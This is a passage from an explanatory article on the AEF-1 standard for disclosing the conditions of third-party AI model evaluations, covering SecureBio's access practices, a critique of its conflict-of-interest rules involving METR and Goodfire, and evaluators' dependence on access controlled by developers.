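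SecureBio, which tests whether AI models could help someone make biological weapons, has published how it applies the AEF-1 standard. It asks for versions of the model without safety filters, discloses which configurations it tested and for how long, and says in its public report if it thinks its access was insufficient. Developers can flag confidential business information, but they may not remove results for being unfavourable. SecureBio says whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions. Transluce plans to use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI.

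The minimum for technical access is low. The assessor of the coding agent can already choose its own queries, and could meet that minimum without seeing any internal sessions. AEF-1 includes the question of whether the access was sufficient for what the evaluators set out to assess, but a yes-or-no answer would be far less useful than the table of granted and refused evidence.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises AEF-1's rules on conflicts of interest. The checklist includes a question about whether any evaluators concurrently work for the company or its direct competitors, but not about whether they recently did or soon will. Bak-Coleman gives the example of METR's October assessment of Anthropic, where METR could answer "No" even though one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Readers could learn of the talks from METR's own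 disclosures, which Bak-Coleman cites, but not from the checklist. Scientific journals commonly ask about a longer period. PNAS, for example, asks about competing interests in the previous 48 months.

Bak-Coleman also points to Goodfire, now one of OpenAI's assessors, in which Anthropic invested in 2025. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not rule out the arrangement. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and disclosure may be enough if the stake is small.

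Another problem Bak-Coleman raises is that an operator can influence today's evaluation through the prospect of future access. A longer list of disclosures would not solve this, and AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time. Adan and colleagues studied who controls the resources evaluators depend on, including computing power, funding and access to models. In twelve African evaluation projects, evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control these resources never had more than partial independence. Those projects differ in many ways from an assessment inside OpenAI or Anthropic, but METR, Apollo and Transluce also depend on access that someone else can end.
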